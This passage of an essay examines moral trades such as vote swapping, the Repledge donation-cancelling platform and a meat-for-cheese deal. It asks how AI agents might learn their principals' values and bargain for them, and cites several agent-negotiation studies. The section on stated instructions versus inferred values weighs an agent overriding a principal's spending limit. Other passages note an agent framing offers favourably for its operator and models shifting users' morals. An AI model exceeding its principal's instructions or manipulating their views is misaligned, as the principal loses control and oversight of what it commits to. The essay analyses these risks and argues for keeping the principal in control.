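In a vote swap, a safe-state voter gains nothing from a partner who was going to vote for the major-party candidate anyway. The voter needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would not have done its part without the deal. Coppock expected this trust to be misplaced in most vote swaps. Someone willing to vote for Hillary Clinton because a stranger in another state votes Green must already find Clinton tolerable, and would presumably vote for her without the swap.

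In a 2016 experiment with the website TrumpTraders.org, Coppock tested whether the chance to swap votes changes how people vote. The subjects were 4,500 supporters of minor candidates in battleground states who had signed up to swap. Coppock randomly chose 500 of them to go unmatched, and it looked to them as if the site had failed to find them a partner. In a survey after the election, 25 percent of the unmatched group said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 57 percent of the group assigned to matching. About a quarter would apparently have voted for her anyway, but the chance to swap changed the votes of roughly another third.

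This is unusually direct evidence on a question that most moral traders can only guess at, but it is shaky. Only 218 people answered the survey, and Coppock had to rely on their own reports of how they voted. Among those assigned to matching, 37 percent said they had completed a swap, compared with 15 percent of the unmatched group. That 22-point difference is too small to explain the whole 32-point difference in reported votes. Some answers may have been wrong, the sample may have been unrepresentative, or the offer of a partner may have swayed people who never completed a swap.

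Coppock suggests that vote swappers may have felt a mild obligation to their partners, with whom they had arranged the deal over Facebook. If so, leaving the conversation to AI agents could make such deals weaker, because voters might feel less obliged to strangers they had never talked to.

Neither the experiment nor the website could establish whether the safe-state partners voted as agreed. Fortune (2016) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to swap votes that year and that nobody could verify their ballots, though some people photographed theirs where that was legal. In Coppock's survey, 54 percent thought people on vote-swapping sites could be trusted.

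In 2024, a student in Arizona wrote in The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's newspaper, about being matched with a Californian to trade votes. The student asked her to vote for Claudia De La Cruz, a socialist candidate, in return for the student's vote for Harris. The student had already voted for Harris, so the Californian would have gained nothing from the trade even if the student had been completely honest. Before making the match, an agent could have asked whether the student had already voted, but it would have had no way to check the answer.

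### Repledge

Repledge was an attempt to offer Rebecca and Christopher's deal to political donors in general. Its co-founder Eric Zolt, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it "Match.com for political opposites" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) describes the plan. Donors would pledge money to a presidential candidate and name a charity. If one candidate's supporters pledged $1,000 and the opponent's supporters pledged $700, then $1,400 would go to the charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate. For each of the first candidate's donors, 30 percent of the pledge would go to the campaign and 70 percent to charity, before fees.

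Repledge's design dealt well with broken promises. A payment company would put a hold on each donor's money during a drive lasting one or two weeks, and nobody could withdraw a pledge after that. Repledge would publish the totals, so donors could check the arithmetic.

The FEC's *Certification* (2012) shows that on 10 May 2012 the commissioners voted on two draft opinions in response to Repledge's request for legal advice. They split 3–3 on each, and the three who supported one draft opposed the other. An opinion needed four votes, so Repledge got no answer. The FEC (2012) announced that the unresolved questions included whether the platform would break the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Ord describes this split, while Pelc writes that the Commission approved the platform, which is also correct but happened in a different year.

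Zolt asked again in August 2015. On 29 October, one draft failed 1–5 and another 3–3, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2015) of that meeting. The commissioners approved a new draft 4–2 on 9 November, according to a second FEC *Certification* (2015). Ord's article had appeared in October.

Pelc reports that Repledge never ran because it lacked funds. Zolt had estimated that the platform would cost about $2 million in 2012, mostly for a system to take credit card payments. Repledge planned to charge a fee of about 1 percent, so donors would have had to pledge $200 million to cover that cost. Pelc thinks the same system would now cost a fraction as much, and AI that writes software should reduce that further.

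The Commission's approval of Repledge might not extend to a platform on which agents negotiated different terms for every donor. Such a platform would probably need a new opinion, because the Commission was reassured that Repledge would treat both candidates identically and apply one fixed matching rule, announced in advance. Ord would eventually like donors to set their own rates, for example by offering to cancel each dollar of their gift against 80 cents pledged to the other side. An agent that knew its principal's values could choose that rate. Ord suggests avoiding election law by cancelling donations to opposed campaign groups, such as those for gun rights and gun control.

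Repledge also had a weakness that no payment system could fix. Suppose a Republican who was going to give $100 to a children's hospital pledged it to the Republican candidate instead and named the hospital as the charity. If Democrats had pledged more in total, the hospital would still get the $100, so the Republican would have given up nothing, but the Democratic campaign would receive $100 less.

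After the company closed, Eric Neyman proposed a similar platform in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*. He estimated that moving 0.1 percent of the $7 billion spent on the 2016 elections to effective charities could have saved a few thousand lives. His *Status update* (2021) reported that the project, by then called Pact, had a team of three and had consulted several lawyers about how to structure the donations.

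### Trades between states

Governments and conservation groups have made much larger deals. Pelc writes that Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, and that Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 of these debt-for-nature swaps have followed. They are mixed moral trades if the government's gain is financial, though a government may also value the forest or want to spend the savings on its poor.

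Norway pays Brazil through the Amazon Fund to preserve the rainforest. The two countries easily found each other and could afford negotiators, but keeping the deal going was harder. Norway stopped paying in 2019, after Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund, and the fund restarted in 2023 under a new Brazilian president. AI could not stop a new government from abandoning its predecessor's policy, though it could help both sides monitor the forest from satellite images.

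Pelc argues that many ordinary trade agreements contain moral trades. A rich country offers access to its market, and a poorer one accepts stricter rules on labour or the environment in return. Critics see such rules as a way to protect the rich country's industries from cheaper competitors. Pelc thinks at least some reflect real moral concern, but either motive can produce the same clause. An agent negotiating for the poorer country would want to know which motive was behind a clause, because a government that cared about workers might accept better inspections instead of a tariff, while one protecting its factories would not.

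### Meat for cheese

The blogger Jeff Kaufman described a much smaller trade in *Ethics Trading* (2015). Kaufman's vegan friend missed cheese, so they agreed that Kaufman would sometimes pass up meat and the friend could then eat some cheese. The friend thought this reduced animal suffering overall, since producing cheese causes much less of it than producing meat. Kaufman saw nothing wrong with eating either, so this was a mixed moral trade. Kaufman gave up only the least appealing meat, and enjoyed the friend's pleasure and the trading.

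Kaufman worried mainly about how to know what meat he would have eaten otherwise. He traded only occasionally, so that he wouldn't lose track of his normal diet. When he was about to serve himself meat, he took half as much or tossed a coin to decide whether to have any. He didn't count a lunch that just happened to be vegetarian.

The coin happens to make cheating harder, because someone who pretends to want a steak to earn credit for refusing it will have to eat the steak half the time. Coppock's experiment used chance for a similar purpose, and a network of agents could do the same by randomly leaving a few willing traders unmatched and observing how they behave. That would show how often people in general would have done their part without a trade, but not whether a particular partner would have.

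The two friends kept their accounts in a shared note, and Kaufman was looking for something better. An agent could easily take over the bookkeeping, but it would still depend on Kaufman to say honestly when he had been about to eat meat.

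## How an agent learns what its principal values

Jeff Kaufman and his vegan friend bargained for themselves, so neither had to explain their values to a negotiator first. Besides knowing Victoria's causes and the things she would never trade, an agent would have to discover her exchange rates, such as the 3 percent of her income that she would give at most for Paul's change of diet, and what she would do without a deal. If she was about to start giving 1 percent anyway, a deal at that figure would cost her nothing. (Whether her agent should admit this to Paul's is another matter.)

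Exchange rates are probably the hardest of these to learn. Most people can name their causes and some of the things they would never do, but few have worked out, for example, what share of their income they would pay for someone else to stop eating meat.

### Asking in an interview

The obvious way for an agent to learn what its principal values is to ask. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, employees at six offices spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read before their agents negotiated trades on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books by interest so that Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal.

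Ten books make 45 pairs, and on average an agent put 61 percent of them in the same order as its person, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A better model may therefore get better terms, but it has little information about anything important that its principal never mentioned.

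Books are also a low-stakes test, because someone who gets the wrong book can give it away, while a badly judged moral trade could cost months of donations. The participants also worked for the company that makes Claude, so they may have been unusually good at talking to it.

A longer interview gives an agent more information about its principal. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes two-hour conversations between an AI interviewer and more than 1,000 Americans. Park, Zou and colleagues built a simulation of each person and compared its responses with that person's own survey answers and behaviour in experiments. The participants repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

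*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70 percent.

These scores divide the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers on a retest. If someone gives the same answer 80 percent of the time, a score of 85 percent means that the simulation matches 68 percent of their answers. The score can exceed 100 percent. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85 percent of the time. Two of their answers would then agree only about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85 percent of the time.

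The 15 points that the interview adds are valuable for moral trade because an agent that relied on demographics would infer similar weights for everyone of Victoria's age, income and education, and would miss the unusual mixes of views that make people good trading partners. But the questions in the General Social Survey mostly cover one issue at a time. A simulation could correctly predict that Victoria opposes factory farming and favours foreign aid without predicting how much progress on one she would give up for progress on the other.

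Interviews also depend on the agent and principal meaning the same thing by the same words. Two people who say they value fairness may mean different things by it. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict how a person interpreted values from examples of how that person had labelled sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics. The model did better with all four kinds of example than with any one kind or none, though results varied between people. Victoria's agent might learn more from her reactions to a few real cases than from hearing that she opposes "cruelty".

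### Offering paired choices

An agent can avoid some of the vagueness of interviews by making its principal choose between two options. Researchers often analyse such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature of an option a weight, β:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the person picks A over B. The right side is the sum of the weighted differences between the options, much like Tomasik's scoring of a change. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Suppose someone's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney imply a weight of 0.6 for each child who depends on the patient and 0.1 for each extra year of life. One dependent child then counts for as much as six extra years of life.

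Learning a person's values from their choices is difficult because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. There were 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. Some pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people in the larger study made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time. For the controversial pairs, 10 to 18 percent of answers across the two studies went against the person's usual choice.

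*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a larger group. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each, 6 to 20 percent of answers to the repeated questions differed from the person's usual choice. Someone at 20 percent would give different answers about a third of the time if asked the same question twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). People were less consistent when they considered more features, when they took longer to answer, and when the two patients were closely matched by the person's own standards.

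This is a concern for moral trade, because an agent has to ask Victoria about deals she finds hard to decide in order to find her limit. But mistakes about those deals do little harm. Suppose her agent starts with a range of 0 to 8 percent and halves it with each question. It asks whether she would give 4 percent for Paul's change of diet, and she says no. It asks about 2 percent, and she says yes. It then asks about 3 percent, where she has no preference and might say anything. Whatever she says, three more correct answers will bring the agent to within about an eighth of a percentage point of her limit.

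A mistake on the first question would be much more serious. If Victoria said yes to 4 percent, the search would never go lower, and her agent might accept a deal that lost her 3 points. But people seem to be most consistent on the easy questions, and the agent could repeat the first one another day. Paired choices should be a reasonable way to find people's limits, if they have them.

Models trained on a person's choices work less well for people whose weights keep changing. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent weights were both less stable than average than for people whose answers and weights were both more stable. The models also tended to get worse over time for the less stable group. A version of GPT-2 (an early language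 model) trained on everyone's choices together made more errors for every group than the individual models did. Today's models are far more capable, but no model can reliably predict an answer that depends on whether the person is tired.

Adding up weights also misrepresents prohibitions. If Victoria would not eat veal at any price, the model can only give veal an enormous negative weight, which implies that a large enough offer would change her mind. Her agent should ask her about prohibitions separately instead of inferring them from her choices.

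### Watching what people do

An agent with access to its principal's messages and bank statements could learn a lot without asking anything. Paul's donations are good evidence that he cares about poverty, because they cost him 10 percent of his income. His shopping shows that he mostly eats meat, which gives the agent a fairly good idea of what he would do without a deal.

His shopping doesn't show what he would accept for giving up meat, because nobody has offered him anything to stop. Victoria's bank statements would be even more misleading, because an agent might conclude from her small gifts to poverty charities that she would never give 1 percent of her income. Few people have been offered a moral trade, so their records rarely show the rates at which they would make one.

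Past behaviour also reflects a person's failures to live up to their values. An agent can't tell from receipts alone whether someone who eats meat every day doesn't care about animals, or is ashamed of it and would welcome a deal that gave them a reason to stop.

What people say in their messages depends on whom they are talking to. *Value Faces* (2026) examines how people present themselves in different relationships by using language models to rate the values they express in each conversation. An agent that read only Victoria's messages to other animal activists might think she cared only about animals, while one that read only her work emails might never learn that she was a vegetarian.

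The models in *Value Faces* rated ten broad values from 1 to 5, and could mark a value as having no evidence in a conversation. That option is sensible for a trading agent too, since people may care about issues they never mention in their emails. Across 12 models and 245 conversations, the ratings from any two models differed by 0.84 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random ratings. But the models' ratings could agree and still be wrong about the person, especially if they were all based on the same partial evidence.

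### Asking during the negotiation

An agent can wait to ask about some of its principal's values until an offer makes them relevant. Victoria's views on proprietary software, for example, don't affect any trade until someone offers to stop using it. Waiting saves her from answering hundreds of hypothetical questions, and she may think harder about a question when a real trade depends on her answer. The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace experiment, couldn't do this because people could not intervene once trading started.

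But a live offer may influence the principal's answer. If Paul's side has just asked for 2 percent, 1 percent may seem like a good deal to Victoria, even though she would have thought it too much a day earlier. Her agent also chooses how to describe the offer, and it has a reason to describe it favourably if its operator earns money from completed deals.

An interviewer can influence someone's values without meaning to. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested language models designed to favour either duties or good overall consequences. It reports that the models changed people's own moral inclinations, and it then asked participants how they would vote on 11 imaginary local policies. An agent that talked to Victoria every week about possible trades could gradually make her more willing to think of everything as tradeable. It would then represent her new values accurately,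 but she might be unhappy to learn that they came from those conversations.

### Why tastes are easier

Each of these methods works better for books than for ethics, partly because people have much more practice at trading goods. Someone who buys novels has seen thousands of prices and can say whether $15 is too much. They also find out afterwards whether they enjoyed the book. Victoria may never see any of the animals that Paul's diet spares, so she gets no comparable feedback on whether 1 percent of her income was a good price.

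The wording of a question can also change the answer. Victoria might like a deal that costs 1 percent of her income when it is described as a way to spare animals, but be repelled by it when it is described as paying Paul to behave decently. Pelc's respondents, for example, became less willing to swap the same donations after reading about vote trading. An agent buying a book could treat such effects as noise, but Victoria's dislike of paying people to be decent may be a moral conviction that her agent ought to respect.

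People can also come to think that their moral views were mistaken, but it makes little sense to call a taste for thrillers mistaken. Victoria might read a book about global poverty, decide that she had badly underrated the problem, and be grateful that her agent had not committed her to her old opinion for ten years. So when her answers change, the agent has to decide whether she has learned something or is just having a bad day.

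An agent can rarely tell what its principal values from choices alone. Many of the more consistent people in Keswani and colleagues' study relied increasingly on whichever feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case an agent should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features at a time, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. The study's sessions were only days apart, and the researchers expect preferences could change more over longer periods.

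### Stated instructions and inferred values

Suppose Victoria tells her agent to reduce animal suffering as much as it can for no more than 1 percent of her income. From her messages and past choices, the agent concludes that she would spend up to 3 percent. Paul's side will accept nothing below 1.5 percent. If the agent follows her instructions, she loses a deal worth 4.5 points to her. If it follows its own estimate, it spends money that she told it not to spend.

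One argument for relying on inferred values is that people leave things out of their instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI system will often take to an extreme whatever its user forgot to mention. Victoria's instructions don't mention honesty or her friendships, so an agent that took her instructions literally might get the most vegetarian meals per dollar by pestering everyone she knows.

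People also differ in how well they write instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a paper from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, compared negotiations between humans with negotiations between agents that bought and sold on people's behalf, following instructions those people had written. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the humans' did. When the agents faced different opponents, their results depended on who had written the instructions as much as on the information and code that the agents shared, and often more.

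*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" and finds that it varies considerably from person to person. The gender and personality of the people instructing the agents helped predict the results, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between humans, so a good negotiator may not be good at instructing an agent.

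In Project Swap, by contrast, the model mattered more than the instructions. Both results could easily be true, because Anthropic itself varied the instructions in its reruns, while *Agentic Interactions* compared instructions that different people had written for themselves. The differences between people may be larger in moral trade, because values are harder to describe than a buyer's goal, which is mostly a low price. Someone who learned their values from a religious community and has never had to defend them may care as deeply as a philosophy graduate but give an agent far less information about those values. An agent that could infer values well would help close that gap.

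The main argument for following stated instructions is that they keep the principal in control. Victoria can check whether her agent spent more than 1 percent, but she can't easily check its claim that she would have been happy to spend 3 percent. An agent that may override her whenever it thinks it knows better could also bring in its developer's moral views, possibly without her or the agent noticing. She may even have set the limit for a reason the agent missed, such as knowing that she gets carried away by appeals about animals.

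The agent could reduce the conflict by writing down what it inferred and asking Victoria to correct it. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that descriptions of a person's values in ordinary language help predict how that person will rate things. The agent might write that Victoria cares about animal suffering wherever it occurs, would give up to about 3 percent to reduce it, and won't put pressure on her friends. She could read that in a minute and strike out anything wrong. Once she approves the description, the inferred values become stated instructions.

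For anything she hasn't approved, the agent could use its inferences to turn down deals but not to go beyond her instructions. It would refuse to pester her friends even though she never forbade it, and it would ask her before offering 1.5 percent. She would miss some good deals if she was slow to reply, but she would know the most her agent could give away.

### Which deals an agent may close alone

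Agency law has long dealt with when one person can make commitments for another. Kolt quotes the standard American definition, under which an agent agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". Software can't legally agree to anything, so the comparison with AI agents is imperfect, but the problem is much the same. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. Kolt then asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, when it must ask for consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents.

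Under American law, a human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. An agent can therefore act on inferred values, but only if it reasonably infers them from the principal's own conduct. An agent that knew only that Victoria was a vegetarian could hardly claim authority to donate part of her income. In most American states, even someone with a power of attorney needs express permission to make gifts from the principal's property. A donation under a moral trade looks much like a gift to an outsider, though it isn't quite one, because Victoria gets something she values in return.

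A principal can also be bound by a deal that they never authorised. If Victoria's own words or conduct gave Paul good reason to think that her agent could speak for her, the law may hold her to what it promised. This rule, called apparent authority, protects Paul, who can't see her private instructions, and gives Victoria a reason to publish her agent's limits. If she does, though, Paul's agent will know the most that hers can offer.

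An agent can carry out a deal by itself if the deal only requires moving money, but not if it depends on how the principal behaves. Paul's agent could promise that Paul would stop eating meat, but the promise would mean little unless Paul had agreed to it. Deals about personal conduct therefore need the principal's consent, whatever the law allows. The best candidates for full automation are deals in which both sides redirect donations, like Rebecca and Christopher's.

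For those deals, whether the agent should ask depends on how sure it is and how much its principal could lose. Suppose Victoria's agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Paul's diet is worth 9 points to her and a 20 percent chance that it is worth only 2. A donation of 1 percent costs her 3 points, so she would gain 6 or lose 1, for an average gain of 4.6. Asking her first would add only 0.2 to that average by avoiding the possible loss. A donation of 2 percent costs her 6 points, so she would gain 3 or lose 4, for an average gain of 1.6, and asking would add 0.8. The agent should ask in that case if the interruption would be less than 0.8 points bad for her.

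This calculation probably makes the agent too willing to act without asking. A principal may accept a one-in-five chance of a bad bargain over a book but object to the same odds on a moral commitment, even if the average result is good. The agent should also ask before any deal that is hard to reverse or that concerns an issue it has never discussed with Victoria. For small, reversible deals, she could give it a standing budget, such as $20 a month to pay other people to change their diets, and review the results later.

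Asking Victoria about every deal wouldn't necessarily give her more control. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, a window told participants after each choice which patient was about to get the kidney, and they had to confirm or go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time, even on the controversial pairs, where 12 to 14 percent of their answers went against their usual choice. To find out whether Victoria really meant to give 1 percent of her income every year, her agent would do better to ask her again a few days later, and to ask why.

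## How agents find a deal and divide the gain

Once Victoria's agent knows roughly what she would give and what she would refuse, it has to find a deal that Paul's agent will accept, even though it can't see what Paul cares about. A good negotiator lists everything that either side could change, guesses how much each item matters to the other side, proposes a package, and uses the reply to improve those guesses.

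A long list helps because the obvious deal is often not the best one. Victoria and Paul's deal covers all meat, but an agent could treat beef separately. Suppose 8.7 of the 9 points Victoria gains come from the chicken, pork and fish that Paul gives up, and only 0.3 from the beef, because one cow provides hundreds of meals. Paul loves steak, so 1.6 of the 2 points he loses come from the beef. If he keeps eating beef and she gives 0.85 percent of her income, she gains 6.15 points and he gains 6.4. If he gave up all meat for 1 percent, each would gain only 6.

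Beef doesn't belong in the deal because Victoria would give at most 0.1 percent of her income for it (0.3 divided by 3), while Paul would want at least 0.2 percent (1.6 divided by 8). An agent could apply the same test to every item on its list if the items' values simply add up, but they may not. If Victoria mainly wanted Paul to stop treating animals as food, a diet that still included steak might be worth very little to her.

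Victoria's agent can discover Paul's love of steak without asking about it. It could offer a choice of two packages that are each worth 6 points to Victoria, such as all meat for 1 percent or all meat except beef for 0.9 percent. Paul would gain 6 from the first and 6.8 from the second, so his agent should choose the second, and Victoria's agent would learn that beef matters to him. It could then test fish the same way.

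Language models already search in a similar way when they bargain over goods. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a test in which models negotiate over online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats to rent. Each model has private weights for terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Before every message, it writes a private note estimating the other side's limit and planning its next move. It then proposes a complete contract, and the deal closes when both sides propose the same one. Without the private notes, one model's score in one-to-one bargaining fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100.

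In AgenticPay, buyer and seller value a dollar equally, so the price only divides the gain, and the other terms determine its size. Moral trade has no such neutral currency. Each 1 percent of income leaves Victoria 3 points worse off on her scale and Paul 8 points better off on his, and nobody can say whether the total gain rises without comparing the two scales.

### Three rules for dividing the gain

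If Paul gives up all meat, as in the original deal, both friends benefit from any donation between 0.25 and 3 percent. Their agents could haggle over the figure or agree to follow a rule.

One simple rule is to make the gains equal. Victoria gains 9 − 3*d* points and Paul gains 8*d* − 2, so under this rule *d* is 1 and each friend gains 6 points.

The Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of the gains:

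(9 − 3*d*)(8*d* − 2) = −24*d*² + 78*d* − 18

This is largest when *d* is 78/48, or 1.625 percent. Victoria gains 4.125 and Paul gains 11. Because both friends have constant rates of exchange, this value of *d* is halfway between their limits, and each gets half of their largest possible gain, which is 8.25 for Victoria and 22 for Paul.

A third rule maximises the sum of the gains, which is 7 + 5*d*. The sum grows as Victoria donates more, so the rule sets her donation at her limit of 3 percent. At that level, Paul gains 22 and she gains nothing.

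But Victoria's points only record her own exchange rates. Her agent could record the same views on a scale ten times as fine, so that Paul's diet was worth 90 points and each 1 percent of her income was worth 30. The sum would then be 88 − 22*d*, which shrinks as she gives more. The rule would switch to 0.25 percent and leave Paul with no gain, although neither friend had changed their mind.

| Rule | Donation | Victoria's gain | Paul's gain | Donation with Victoria's points multiplied by ten |
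|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 1% | 6 | 6 | 2.42% |
| Nash | 1.625% | 4.125 | 11 | 1.625% |
| Largest sum | 3% | 0 | 22 | 0.25% |

The equal-gains figure also moves, but in the opposite direction. Victoria now appears to gain a great deal from the trade, so the rule makes her give more to equalize the gains. The Nash figure does not change, because the product of the gains is ten times larger at every possible donation, and the same donation still gives the largest product.

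The sum is meaningful only if someone decides how many of Paul's points equal one of Victoria's. That would mean deciding how much animals matter compared with the poor, which is what the two friends disagree about. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, note that such comparisons between moral theories are hard to justify in advance. They add that summing utilities favours fanatics, since a small group with strong enough opinions can outweigh everyone else. For example, an agent whose principal thought each chicken's death as bad as a person's would get its way in almost every deal.

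A serious argument for the sum is that if ten times as much really is at stake for Victoria as for Paul, a rule that can't take this into account seems to miss something important. The economist John Harsanyi thought, for similar reasons, that we can't avoid comparing people's utilities. But Victoria and Paul only need a figure that both can accept, and the Nash solution gives them one without ranking their causes. They can leave open what would be best overall.

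The Nash solution still requires each friend to say how much better one outcome is than another, which some moral views don't allow. It also depends on the default. If Victoria would have given 0.5 percent without any deal, the range of acceptable donations would run from 0.75 to 3.5 percent, and the Nash figure would rise to 2.125 percent. The figure is halfway between the two limits, so with the original default, her agent could lower it to 1.125 percent by convincing Paul's agent that she would give no more than 2 percent.

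### What people think is a fair compromise

Agents might choose the rule that people prefer. Moore and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that their local health department was choosing between three proposals, which helped three groups of equal size by different amounts. In one example, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Other questions were about waiting times, travel times and years of life.

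People strongly preferred the product rule to the sum rule. When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product rule and 37 matched the sum rule. The other 63 went to the proposal that neither rule recommended. Charts raised the product rule's share to between 67 and 76 percent, even when the chart displayed each proposal's sum as an area. People also preferred the product rule to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

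The preference is less certain for people who saw only numbers, because many of them may have been guessing. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 percent of their answers matched it, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Showing charts also raised the share of matching answers, to at least 64 percent.

The experiment was also easier than a moral trade because every group's benefit within a question was in the same unit, so nobody had to compare a spared chicken with a dollar for the poor. The participants were judging other people's interests rather than their own, and the request for the "best compromise" may have encouraged them to look for an even split. They would probably have disliked a deal that gave Paul 22 points and Victoria nothing. It is harder to guess whether they would have preferred 1.625 percent to 1 percent, since the equal gains at 1 percent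 would mean nothing to someone who knew the points were on different scales.

### How well agents bargain over goods

A fair rule is not much use if the agents can't find good deals to apply it to. Liu and colleagues tried five models on AgenticPay's 160 tasks. A valid deal reached quickly earns about 20 points out of 100, however poor its terms. A perfect score requires an immediate deal that creates the largest possible gain and splits it equally.

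| Model | Score | Negotiations that ran out of time | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 3.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 7.5% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 8.2% | 3.2 |

The models nearly always agreed on something, but their deals left 33 to 43 percent of the possible gain unclaimed. Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that came close to the Pareto frontier without being too lopsided, though one side could still take about 72 percent of the gain. No model met this standard in more than 8.9 percent of its deals. Claude reached the frontier most often, in 21.2 percent of deals, but usually on lopsided terms. GPT-5.4 reached it in only 14.5 percent, but made about as many deals as Claude that were both efficient and fair.

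Agents did much better in a study of supply chains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over how much a buyer would order and pay. Only the buyer knew what demand to expect. They compared 9,840 negotiations with how two perfectly rational negotiators would have played, each drawing the right conclusions from the other's offers. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain, before any deduction for delay.

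The agents were slow, taking about three rounds where rational players would have averaged 1.25. Liang and Xu calculate that the delay would destroy 21 to 34 percent of the gain if each extra round reduced it. Such a delay would rarely matter in moral trade, since software can exchange a few more messages in seconds and the deals cover months or years of conduct.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because of what the agents knew. Liang and Xu told their agents the formulas for both sides' profits and the odds of high or low demand, and the agents had to settle only a quantity and a payment. In AgenticPay, each side had hidden weights on several terms. Moral trade is more like AgenticPay, and harder still, because Victoria's agent is unsure even of her own principal's weights. Agents like these would probably find the simple deal in which Paul gives up meat, but they might well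 miss the better one in which he keeps eating steak.

More capable models should miss fewer of these deals. The most capable models in the supply-chain study captured 98.9 percent of the possible gain, compared with 91.0 percent for the weakest group. They also took slightly more rounds, apparently because they kept trying new proposals while the weaker models settled for an early one.

In 19.2 percent of the weakest group's negotiations, one side made a worse mistake and accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6 percent of negotiations between mid-range models and never between the best ones. A company can prevent such losses by using ordinary software to check the profit on each contract before signing. Victoria's agent could run a similar check on a moral trade, but the check would be only as accurate as the agent's estimate of her values.

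### When one side has the better agent

Differences between agents also affect who gets the gain. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't tell the participants how the versions differed, or which one was real, until the end.

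People with the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Half of the items cost $12 or less, so these differences were not trivial. One seller using Opus got $65 for a broken bicycle, but got only $38 from the same buyer for the same bicycle when using Haiku.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both parties, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus deals and 11 preferred their Haiku deals.

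Moral traders would find a bad bargain even harder to spot, because there is no going rate for a friend's change of diet, whereas someone who sells a bicycle for $38 can look up what similar bicycles cost. If Paul's agent talked Victoria's up to 2.5 percent, she would still gain 1.5 points and could be happy with the deal. She couldn't know that an evenly matched agent might have saved her more than a third of the money.

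A principal can't judge how well an agent will bargain from its general ability alone. Liang and Xu found that the more capable model took a larger share of the gain when both models came from the same company, but that the company mattered more than capability when they came from different ones. When both models came from the same company, the buyer averaged 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the gain against other companies' models.

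Instructions to be tough made little difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices. In the supply-chain study, by contrast, each agent's prompt stated how patient it was, and the other side knew this too. These statements accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the study could explain. A principal who is in a hurry could therefore instruct their agent to bargain as if they were not.

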